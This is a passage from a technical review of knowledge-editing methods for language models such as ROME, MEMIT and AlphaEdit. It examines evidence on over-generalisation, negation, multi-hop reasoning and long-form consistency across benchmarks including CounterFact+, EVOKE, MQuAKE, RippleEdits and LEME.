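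The old answer overtakes the new one later, at the end of the prompt. Each attention block has several heads, which move information between tokens separately. A few heads in the later layers add a strong signal for the old answer. When Xie and colleagues switched off these heads in Llama-3 after ROME edits, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, but the new answer's rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. So the heads are part of the cause, but the old answer usually stayed ahead without them.

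Xie and colleagues then split each head's output matrix into separate directions. In several heads, a small set of these directions yielded the old answer in more than 60% of cases and the new one in fewer than 10%. They conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge. But the prefixes usually name the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from the prompt, so copying could produce the same result without any stored fact. A prefix that named a third, unrelated answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

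Other evidence suggests the old fact does survive. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a single prefix to bring back old answers. It restored the unedited model's top answer for about 80% of edited facts not used to train it. One prefix can't contain the separate answers for all these facts, so the edited model must still be able to produce them.

### When the model should follow the text

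Reverting to the old answer is a failure only if the preceding text gives no good reason for it. "Ankara has several large universities" is no reason for the model to change its answer for Gazi University from Glasgow back to Ankara, and neither is a question that merely mentions Ankara. But if the text says "Before the university moved to Scotland", Ankara is the right answer to the question that follows. If the user supplies a newer document that places the headquarters in Izmir, the model should normally answer "Izmir".

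By this standard, most CHED prefixes are fair tests, because they make no claim about the edited fact. Xie and colleagues' questions are fair too, but a summary of Joe Biden may well state that he was president, which would make it evidence for the old answer. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses prompts that challenge the edit directly. One rejects the new answer and asks the model to rethink, while another asserts the old fact and includes a ready-made apology from the model. Whether the model should keep the new answer depends on how far its operator wants it to trust users, so testers need to decide this before scoring the answers.

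Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, separates four kinds of passage: one that agrees with the model's memory, one that reports a genuine update, one that makes a plain false claim, and one that backs the false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. A model that accepts every passage does well on true updates and badly on false claims, and a single rate of "resistance to context" would hide that difference.

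Anand applied this test to unedited facts after making 1,000 other edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When each question came with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document, accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after a cautious form of LoRA. MEMIT made the model more likely to follow the documents and LoRA made it less likely, but both made it worse at choosing between its memory and a document. The LoRA model's MMLU score did not change, so a check of general ability would have missed the damage.

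## Does an edited model give the new answer where it is wrong?

Models edited with locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT rarely give the new answer for other subjects, but they often give it for other questions about the same subject. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts do not reveal this fault because they leave out the edited subject. Researchers have since tested for it by adding the edited subject to the prompt, asking about its other properties and negating the edited statement.

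### Mentioning the edited subject

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used the editing method ROME to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. When the text had already mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts".

To measure the effect, they built CounterFact+, which puts the edit statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the test puts "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" before "The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer for Montesquieu is still French. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit target.

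| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent text from the prompt. The added sentence alone therefore does not explain about 26 points of the loss for ROME, 22 for MEMIT and 5 for constrained fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning now looks like the safest method, though a weak edit would also have little effect on other prompts.

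The neighbourhood score compares only two answers, so it doesn't detect changes in the probability of others. In the Louvre example, the edit also made "Vatican" more likely. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore compared the full next-token probabilities of the edited and unedited models, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Adding the edit statement to the prompt increased the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but less than twofold for constrained fine-tuning. Both models received the same added sentence, so the comparison largely removes the effect of the ordinary tendency to repeat it.

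### The EVOKE benchmark

CounterFact+ shows that the edited subject's name can affect the answer to a question about someone else. Zhang and colleagues built a broader benchmark, EVOKE, to find which kinds of question trigger the wrong answer. It contains 1,489 false facts from CounterFact and RippleEdits, a dataset for testing the consequences of edits. One record changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia.

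| Task | Prompt | Right answer after the edit | Prompts in EVOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing prompt | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia | 1,489 |
| Rewording | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia | 2,062 |
| Same subject | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician | 458 |
| Other subject | Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |
| Two steps | What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | cheesesteaks | 822 |
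| Edit statement first | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |

The editing prompt and its rewordings test whether the model recalls the new fact. In the other four tasks, "Philadelphia" is always wrong, so a high probability for it is a sign of over-generalisation.

For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues record the probabilities of the right answer *a*, the answer before the edit *a*ᵒˡᵈ and the edit target *o*\*. They then compute two scores from them, with brackets counted as in the CounterFact formulas:

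$$\text{Editing Overfit Score}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(a)>P(o^{*})\big],\qquad \text{Answer Modify Score}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(a)>P(a^{\text{old}})\big]$$

Suppose that, after the edit, the model answers the question about food by giving "cheesesteaks" a probability of 12%, "jellied eels" (a London dish) 4% and "Philadelphia" 40%. The Answer Modify Score counts 1, because the new dish is more probable than the old one. The Editing Overfit Score counts 0, because the city is more probable than either dish. A high Editing Overfit Score therefore means little overfitting, despite the name. The paper's verbal definition gets this backwards, but its formula and results do not.

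### What happened to GPT-J

The next table gives the results for GPT-J, in percent. The rewording column shows how often the new answer scored higher than the old one, and the other columns show how often the right answer scored higher than the new answer.

| Method | Rewording | Same subject | Other subject | Two steps | Edit statement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.5 | 80.4 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 64.8 |
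| Fine-tuning | 97.7 | 61.5 | 9.7 | 25.6 | 4.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 45.4 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 56.3 |
| MEND | 54.2 | 33.8 | 53.1 | 84.4 | 29.4 |
| ROME | 99.3 | 6.8 | 79.6 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 17.7 | 82.1 | 50.5 | 39.3 |

ROME's edits carried over to almost every rewording and did little damage to answers about other subjects. But on other questions about the edited subject, the model ranked the right answer above the edit target in only 6.8% of cases, down from 80.4% before editing. With 458 questions, sampling error is at most a few percentage points, too small to explain this drop.

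A model can rank the edit target above the right answer without giving the target as its answer. Even unedited GPT-J ranked the target higher on a fifth of same-subject questions, probably because it gave the right answers an average probability of only 7%. The target's probability is therefore more informative. ROME raised the target's average probability from 0.6% to 54.2% on same-subject questions, so the target was probably the model's most likely answer in many cases. On questions about other subjects, the average rose only from 0.3% to 2.5%.

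The shared subject key predicts this pattern, because words after the subject can't affect the key. In "The profession of Spike Hughes is", the words before the name change the key slightly, but evidently not enough to block the edit. Max Mosley's name produces a different key, so the edit has little effect on prompts about him. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) calls this a "Subject-Dominant Shortcut", in which the optimised vector encodes the new object directly and bypasses the computation that would normally use the relation.

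Fine-tuning does not use a subject key, and it makes different errors. On questions about other subjects, the right answer was more probable than the target only 9.7% of the time, as if the model had learned to output "Philadelphia" after "originates from" for any subject. Fine-tuning scored better on same-subject questions, at 61.5%, but that figure may be a misprint. It is hard to reconcile with the probabilities printed beside it, which average 37.5% for the target and 0.4% for the right answer.

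Zhang and colleagues also varied the text that MEMIT uses to compute an edit. Adding rewordings of the new fact made all four kinds of over-generalisation worse, while adding other facts about the same subject reduced all four. This fits the explanation, since rewordings only strengthen the link between subject and target, whereas other facts penalise a vector that always produces the target. However, the gain on same-subject questions comes partly from the added facts having the same form as the test prompts.

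On two-step questions, ROME raised the average probability of the right answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, but it also raised the average probability of the edit target, a wrong answer to these questions, from 0.27% to 41.0%. In one example, an edit changed the country of Bhamdoun, a Lebanese town, to Portugal. The edited model was then asked for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is located. Its answer was "Portugal", followed by a statement that Lisbon was Portugal's capital.

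Newer models have the same fault. On Llama-2-7B, the right answer to same-subject questions beat the target in 97.4% of cases before editing, but in only 45.6% after ROME and 23.4% after MEMIT. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues repeated the original tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The target beat the right answer on 51 to 67% of same-subject questions after ROME edits, compared with 2 to 6% before editing. The rate after MEMIT edits was somewhat higher. On questions about other subjects, the target beat the right answer in 15 to 21% of cases after edits by either method, up from 10 to 16% before editing. ROME's errors are less extreme than on GPT-J but follow the same pattern. Ye and colleagues also asked the models the two-step questions in an ordinary chat, and the results were much better.

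### Negating the edited statement

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* criticizes editing more broadly, comparing it to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Both methods look for a small change that produces a chosen output, whether or not the change makes sense. The paper therefore suggests that editing may rely on shortcuts instead of meaning. The analogy alone proves little, but it suggests a test. If an edit merely links the subject to the target, adding "not" to the prompt should hardly change the output.

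The paper's experiments cover nine locate-then-edit methods and four datasets: CounterFact, zsRE, WikiCounterFact and MQuAKE. Each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Some runs installed affirmative statements ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") and others negated ones ("is not English"). The test prompts ended in either "is" or "is not". The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit produced exactly the edit target.

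| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |

When the edit and the test disagree, the target is the wrong answer, but the model still usually gave it on three of the four datasets. The other methods had similar results. After affirmative CounterFact edits, the edited model gave the target on 67 to 77% of negated prompts. MEMIT-LTI, Zhang and colleagues' modification of MEMIT to reduce overfitting, lowered the rate only slightly, from 69.4% with plain MEMIT to 66.9%.

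### How unedited models handle "not"

The paper does not report how the models answered negated prompts before editing, so it is unclear from its figures how much of the failure the edits caused. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but later work on negation gives a rough baseline.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions that eight unedited models had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its answer most often, including in 86.5% of cases when the prompt was an unfinished sentence such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".

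CounterFact's prompts have the same form. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave the target on 95.6% of the affirmative prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones, about three quarters as often. By this comparison, adding "not" affects answers about edited facts at least as much as answers about ordinary ones. The comparison is approximate because it involves a slightly newer Llama model, different facts and a judgement of meaning instead of an exact match.

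Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. In their account, models process negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favoured alternative of the same kind. The suppression is too weak when the original answer has too much support. Editing methods push the target's probability very high, so their edits should be hard to negate for this reason alone. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise found the weakness in unedited models. These models contain components that process negation correctly, but attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts that lead to wrong answers.

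Editing may still add to the problem. On PopQA, whose questions resemble those of zsRE, unedited Llama-3.1 repeated its answer in 57% of cases. A model edited with AlphaEdit gave the target answer on 87.5% of negated zsRE prompts. Only testing the same model on the same facts before and after editing could confirm that editing explains the difference.

An edit that installs "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" gives the model no reason to stop answering "French" to the affirmative prompt. Yet after negated edits like this one, the model gave the edit target (here, "English") on 83.0% of the affirmative CounterFact prompts, which contain no "not" for it to misread. The editing algorithm explains this result. It can't install "not English" as such, only make the word "English" more likely, and it ties that change to the subject's name, which appears in both prompts.

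*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that using AlphaEdit to install 1,000 negated statements in a model slightly improved its judgements of negated text but did not resolve its difficulties with negation.

There is therefore good evidence that edits rely on a shortcut from subject to target. It comes mainly from the negated edits and from EVOKE's same-subject questions, which have an unedited baseline. The figures for affirmative edits and negated prompts are the most striking, but they are the weakest evidence for the shortcut.

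### Why WikiCounterFact is different

On WikiCounterFact, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the target on only 4.2% of negated prompts, and none of the other methods exceeded 8.2% with Llama-3. The paper's table contradicts its claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets, and the statement in its discussion that the error rate is usually higher on WikiCounterFact than on the other datasets.

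The scoring rule accounts for much of the low figure. On 78.2% of the same negated prompts, the edited model still gave the target a higher probability than the old object, which is all the more lenient CounterFact rule requires. But the model usually produced something else. After "is not", this could be a word such as "known" or "clear", which would not show that the model had understood the negation.

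The edits were also weaker from the start. AlphaEdit's model produced the target on only 65.4% of affirmative prompts, so a modest drop in the target's probability would often be enough to stop it from ranking first.

Still, the word "not" clearly had some effect on the model's answers on this dataset. After negated edits, the model gave the target on 64.2% of negated prompts but only 36.2% of affirmative ones. If the edits had linked the subject to the target regardless of the words in between, the two scores would have been similar.

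### True or false?

The paper's other test asks the edited model to judge the new fact instead of producing it. The prompt tells the model to act as a strict fact-checker and to answer "True" or "False" to a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". These are AlphaEdit's results, in percent:

| Dataset | Llama-3: produces target | Llama-3: true-or-false score | Qwen2.5: produces target | Qwen2.5: true-or-false score |
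|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 31.2 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 70.9 | 82.4 | 47.3 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.4 | 65.8 | 42.0 | 16.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 33.5 | 14.2 | 16.8 |

The paper reports a significant drop for all methods, but AlphaEdit shows none with Llama-3 on WikiCounterFact. EMMET's score rose sharply with Qwen2.5 on MQuAKE, from 38.2% for producing the target to 74.1% on the true-or-false test.

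Because of how the paper selects cases, a score of 50% does not indicate guessing. The paper drops every statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, and every statement to which the unedited model answered neither "True" nor "False". It keeps statements that the model called true before the edit and false afterwards, and counts them as failures. An unedited model would therefore score 0, because the filter would remove all its "True" answers.

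To see what guessing would score, let *p* be the share of statements that the model calls true before the edit, and *q* the share that it calls true afterwards, regardless of content. If the two answers are independent, the expected score is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{1-pq}$$

With *p* = 0.2, a model that answers at random after the edit (*q* = 0.5) scores 44%. A model that has only become more inclined to answer "True" (*q* = 0.9) scores 88% without learning anything. A score near 50% therefore shows that many verdicts changed, but not that the model learned the facts. EMMET's 74.1% may reflect the same inclination to answer "True".

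Scores well below 50% mean the model rejected most of the new facts that remained after filtering. With AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 produced the target for 86.0% of CounterFact edits but accepted only 31.2% of the statements counted in the true-or-false test. This is a real inconsistency between formats, like the failures on multiple-choice questions, although the filter exaggerates it by removing some correct answers. Instructing the model to be a strict fact-checker may also make it more likely to answer "False".

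The test contains no statements that should be false after the edit, so it can't distinguish knowledge of the new fact from a general preference for one answer. In the Darrieux example, a model that had learned the new fact would accept "English" and reject both the old answer, "French", and an unrelated language such as "Spanish".

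## Can an edited model reason from the new fact?

Edited models are bad at drawing conclusions from a new fact when they have to answer immediately, but much better when they can write an ordinary chat reply. For about three years, researchers mostly tested immediate answers and usually concluded that a model can repeat an edited fact but not reason with it. Experiments from October 2026 challenge that view.

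### Two-step questions and implied facts

Take again the edit that changes the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. Other answers should then change too.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Harvard | Reed College |
| Who founded the company that makes Windows? | Bill Gates | Steve Jobs |
| Was Steve Jobs a founder of Microsoft? | No | Yes |

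The question about the college names the edited subject, Microsoft. The model has to connect Microsoft to Jobs, then Jobs to Reed College. It learned the second connection before the edit, and the edit request doesn't mention it. The question about Windows doesn't name Microsoft, so the model must first identify the company. The answer to that question is the edit target. The last question needs no further knowledge because its answer follows logically from the new fact.

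### MQuAKE and its faults

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced the best-known test that uses such questions. Each question chains two to four facts from Wikidata, and an edit has changed at least one of them. GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of every question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly.

*MQuAKE* reported that GPT-J answered 43.4% of the questions correctly before editing but only 7.6% after ROME edits, although the edited model did well on rewordings of the edited facts. A later version of the paper, based on corrected data, gives almost the same result, 40.5% before editing and 7.4% after. Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised its score to 19.9%, about half the unedited model's score.

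The data needed correcting because many official answers were wrong. Most studies use a subset of 3,000 cases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepEdit* that 998 of these answers become wrong if one model receives the edits for all 3,000 cases, because an edit for one question changes a fact that another relies on. They removed those cases and released the remaining 2,002 as a new benchmark.

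*MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports further faults. Some edits contradict each other, with one making Nintendo the producer of the Ford Mustang and another making Fiat the producer. In 672 cases, all three versions of the question leave out a step. For example, "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" should have asked about the religion of Mohler's employer. If researchers also test questions that should keep their old answers, editing 100 cases is enough to spoil 67% of the dataset. The MQuAKE team's correction removes the conflicts between edited cases but leaves the incomplete questions.

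These faults don't overturn the main finding. Conflicts between cases can't arise when researchers edit and test one case at a time. Removing the 998 broken cases also made little difference to weight-editing scores. With all the edits installed at once, Llama-2-7b-chat edited with MEND scored 3.9% on the original subset and 4.1% on the cleaned one.

The incomplete questions may exaggerate the fall after editing. An unedited model can get Mohler's religion right without using the employer, so editing the employer need not change its answer. But these questions make up only 22% of the subset, and GPT-J's corrected score fell by 33 points.

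MQuAKE also mixes questions that test different abilities. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that the edit target is the final answer in 241 of 300 two-step cases, as in the question about Windows. Plain fine-tuning got 81 to 89% of these right, but only about 30% of the cases where the target is an intermediate step, as in the question about the college. A model that gives the edit target too readily can therefore do well on MQuAKE without much reasoning.

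### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones, half of which are about popular subjects. One example adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

| What the test checks | Example |
|---|---|
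| Logical consequences | Prince is now a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| A further fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| A question that doesn't name the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
| Another name for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
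| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the editing prompt, and only tests for which the model already knew the necessary facts. Averaged over the six kinds of test, MEND, ROME and MEMIT scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Scores varied widely between kinds of test. They were at least 86.8% for other names in every setting, but ROME on GPT-2 XL scored about 38% on both kinds of two-step question and 26.5% on logical consequences.

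Models had the most trouble with the consequences of an edit when its subject was well known, because such subjects have more connected facts. On logical consequences, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for well-known ones.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The models still had to answer within 20 tokens, so the short answer format can't be the only reason that weight edits did badly. The comparison isn't exact, because each method was scored only on its own successful edits. ROME also did better than prompting on one set of two-step questions when the model was GPT-NeoX.

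### The same kind of question in a chat

Ye and colleagues argue that these tests set the wrong standard for an edit. They distinguish two ways an edited model could answer the question about the college. In *direct generalisation*, the edit itself changes the model's immediate response to the whole question, so that "Reed College" becomes the most likely continuation. Their identifiability argument implies that fitting the edit can't guarantee this.

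In *compositional generalisation*, the model combines separate pieces of knowledge. Write φ for the function that takes a subject to its answer under a given relation. The edited model then needs

$$\varphi_{\text{founder}}(\text{Microsoft})=\text{Steve Jobs},\qquad \varphi_{\text{college}}(\text{Steve Jobs})=\text{Reed College}$$

and a procedure for applying one function after the other. The edit has to supply only the first equation. The model learned the second in its original training, along with the procedure. Chat models practise that procedure in conversations, so Ye and colleagues expected it to work better there than in unfinished sentences.

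To test this, they took the two-step questions from EVOKE, the benchmark on which models edited with ROME had over-generalised heavily. They sent the questions to four edited chat models as ordinary user messages in each model's standard chat format, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Each model held one edit at a time. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored every reply from 0 to 5 for fluency and for factuality, meaning whether the answer follows from the new fact. The table gives the average factuality scores, rescaled to 0–100.

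| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The unedited models score between 3.4 and 8.4, so the edits must account for nearly all of the success. ROME reached 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, even though it made the same model prefer the edit target to the right answer on 67% of other questions about the edited subject in the usual raw-text test. A model can therefore over-generalise badly in one test and still reason from the new fact in another.

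The average score was 65.8, but 56.7% of replies got full marks and 24.2% got zero, so only about a fifth fell in between. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model usually either completes the whole chain or makes no use of the edit.

They also report that scores rise with the ability of the model. This holds for ROME and MEMIT, using their ordering of the models, but fine-tuning and MEND both scored lower on Llama-3.1-8B than on Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model about one-sixteenth the size. Four models from different families are too few to separate ability from other differences. The smallest model also scored 49.6 with ROME, which suggests that these questions don't require much reasoning ability.

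Most of the correct replies contained written steps. Before editing, 75% of Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers went through the steps in order, and after ROME edits 81.3% did. In other replies the model gave the final answer straight away, sometimes with an explanation afterwards. Ye and colleagues did not report the share for incorrect replies, so these figures don't show that writing out the steps led to the correct answers.

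The judge's scores seem reliable. On a sample of 100 replies, human raters gave an average factuality score of 3.17 out of 5 and the judge gave 3.21, with a correlation of 0.88 between them. After ROME edits, fluency fell from 98.4 to 90.2 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 97.4 to 77.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Do edits fail to integrate, or did the tests suppress reasoning?

The older results suggest that an edit changes one answer without connecting it to the rest of the model's knowledge. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes a model that can name the new prime minister but not the party the prime minister leads. Ye and colleagues reply that the tests required an immediate answer in raw text, and that even a capable unedited model rarely answers a complex question that way.

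Shi's measurements support part of that reply. Three unedited models, asked to answer within ten tokens, got only 51 to 54% of two-step questions right from memory, although they had learned 86 to 91% of the facts needed for the second step. After editing with AlphaEdit, they got 46 to 53% right on questions that depended on the new fact and a further fact about the edit target. By this measure, an edited fact was almost as usable as an ordinary one. A low score on two-step questions can therefore reflect a general weakness in answering them immediately.

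But the same experiments give the clearest evidence that edits do not integrate with the model's other knowledge. When the edited fact came second in the chain and the question didn't name its subject, AlphaEdit scored only 2 to 12%. This is expected from the algebra of locate-then-edit methods, which ties the edit to the subject's name. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* adds that models tend to look up facts about an unnamed subject in deeper layers than these methods usually edit.

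Fine-tuned models fail for a different reason. Shi compared their internal state at a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a person with the unedited model's state when it reads the new country's name. Fine-tuning had hardly moved the state at the phrase towards the one for the new country, even though the model could give the new fact. When Shi replaced the state at the phrase with the one for the new country, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after various kinds of fine-tuning rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. The model could already do the second step, but the first step had not produced the new country in a form that the second could use.

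This could reconcile the two positions. If a chat model first writes "The founder of Microsoft is Steve Jobs", it has answered a prompt very close to the one used for the edit, and edits usually work on such prompts. The name "Steve Jobs" is then in the text, and the model can continue from it as from any other name. Written reasoning turns a question the model can't handle into two that it can, without making the edit any better integrated. This would explain why ROME edits work in chat despite failing in raw text. If so, they should still fail whenever the model has to answer without writing the intermediate step.

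### What the chat result leaves open

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the chat format. Ye and colleagues' raw-text measure compares the probabilities of two answers, while their chat measure is a judge's score for a whole reply. In raw text, Qwen3.5-9B already gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit target on about 70% of the two-step questions after ROME edits. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to ask the same edited model the same questions in both formats, with and without room to write out its reasoning, and score all the answers in the same way.

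The evaluation also lacks a comparison with a model that has the new fact in its prompt. Without one, the 24.2% of zero scores are hard to interpret. The judge gives zero to a reply that uses the old fact, rejects the new one or is empty. In one such reply, after a MEMIT edit, the model began with the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one. A model might do the same with an implausible claim in its prompt, and the zero scores would then be partly due to the use of false facts for testing.

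High factuality scores don't rule out other errors. After an edit changed the location of Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, the model correctly listed Switzerland's official languages but placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which was not part of the edit. *PokeMQA* (2023) proposed a stricter measure that counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is also right, though it requires the model to write its steps in a fixed format.

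Most importantly, EVOKE's two-step questions generally name the edited subject, so the chat experiment provides little evidence about questions that don't, like the one about Windows. AlphaEdit did badly on such questions in Shi's tests. Written reasoning might help with these too, because the model could write "Microsoft" before looking up the founder, but these results don't show whether it does.

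### Does other recent work agree?

Other work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tests different models or methods, so it neither confirms nor refutes the chat result. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* found that edited models often give the answer to the edited step regardless of the question, but it used GPT-J, which has no chat training. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* analyzes the mechanism in GPT-2 Large, an even older model. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports good results from training models to reason step by step with edited facts. However, its system retrieves those facts into the prompt, so the results don't show that a model can reason from an edit to its weights.

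The medical benchmark MedEditBench comes closer to testing this, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. After being edited with AlphaEdit or ROME, the model still failed on most of the new clinical scenarios. Reasoning was evidently not enough to make these edits useful, although the questions were harder than EVOKE's and the edits often failed on the original questions too.

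*ThinkEval* (2025) points out that a model may also be able to reason its way back to the old fact from related knowledge that the edit left in place. For example, an edit might change the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs but leave in place the fact that Bill Gates started a software company with Paul Allen in 1975, which is evidence against the edit. *ThinkEval* therefore calls an edit "deep" to *n* steps only if no chain of up to *n* reasoning steps leads from the model's remaining knowledge to the old fact. By that standard, a more capable model could be harder to edit, because it can follow longer chains, both from the new fact and back to the old one.

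## Does an edit last through long answers and thousands of later edits?

An edited fact usually survives in a long answer, but other facts in the answer often change along with it. Long runs of edits do more harm. Older methods ruin the model within a few hundred or a few thousand edits. Newer ones have kept high scores after more than 20,000 edits, although mostly under lenient scoring rules.

### Articles about the edited subject

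In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write whole paragraphs instead of a few words. Their test, LEME, requests two articles after each edit. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, one article is about the tower and the other is about the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. They used Wikidata to choose a second topic closely linked to both the edited subject (the tower) and the old object (Paris), because a contradiction is most likely to show there. The prompts list properties to cover, such as the city and the architect, but the model has to fill them in.

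Each article gets ratings from 1 to 7 for five qualities:

- edit consistency: the article treats the new fact as true
- factual consistency: facts that held before the edit are still right
- internal consistency: the articles contradict neither themselves nor each other
- topicality: the text stays on its subject
- naturalness: the text reads fluently

Computer science students rated 12 pairs of articles from each of three sources: unedited Llama-2-7b-chat, the same model after ROME edits, and the researchers themselves, who wrote as if the edits were true. The students rated the unedited model above ROME on almost everything except edit consistency and topicality. But 12 pairs are few, and the students agreed only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Rosati and colleagues therefore trained a small model on ratings by GPT-4 and the students,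 and used it to rate articles for 300 edits. These are its average ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Method | New fact, subject's article | New fact, related article | Other facts, subject's article | Agreement between articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| New fact in the prompt | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
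| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

ROME and MEMIT were best at keeping the new fact in the article about the subject, but they altered many of the other facts. Rosati and colleagues single out these two methods for "factual drift", although constrained fine-tuning did nearly as badly on this model. Putting the new fact in the prompt left the other facts almost unchanged.

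Some of this drift is correct. If the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, its country should change to Italy, but LEME counts that as a lost fact. People also wrote articles as if the edits were true, and theirs preserved more of the old facts than ROME's did, so these correct changes explain only part of the drift.

The usual short-answer scores hardly predicted these ratings. They correlated with edit consistency at 0.10 to 0.17, and with factual and internal consistency at −0.08 to 0.05. Noisy ratings weaken any correlation, and so do short-answer scores that are nearly all perfect. Even so, a high efficacy score is evidently a poor guide to the quality of a paragraph.

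Rosati and colleagues also read the 20 lowest-rated results for each method on two models. After MEMIT changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the model described a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s. Another article credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. An article about Milan, which an edit had placed in Japan, gradually turned into one about Tokyo. These are the worst cases, so they don't show how common such errors are.

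Edits that had to overturn something the model already knew did slightly worse than edits that supplied a new fact. Rosati and colleagues found that only 8% of the CounterFact edits on GPT-J and 18% on Llama-2-7b-chat overturned a known fact. Average scores on CounterFact may therefore understate how hard it is to replace a fact the model already knows.

### Long texts as edits

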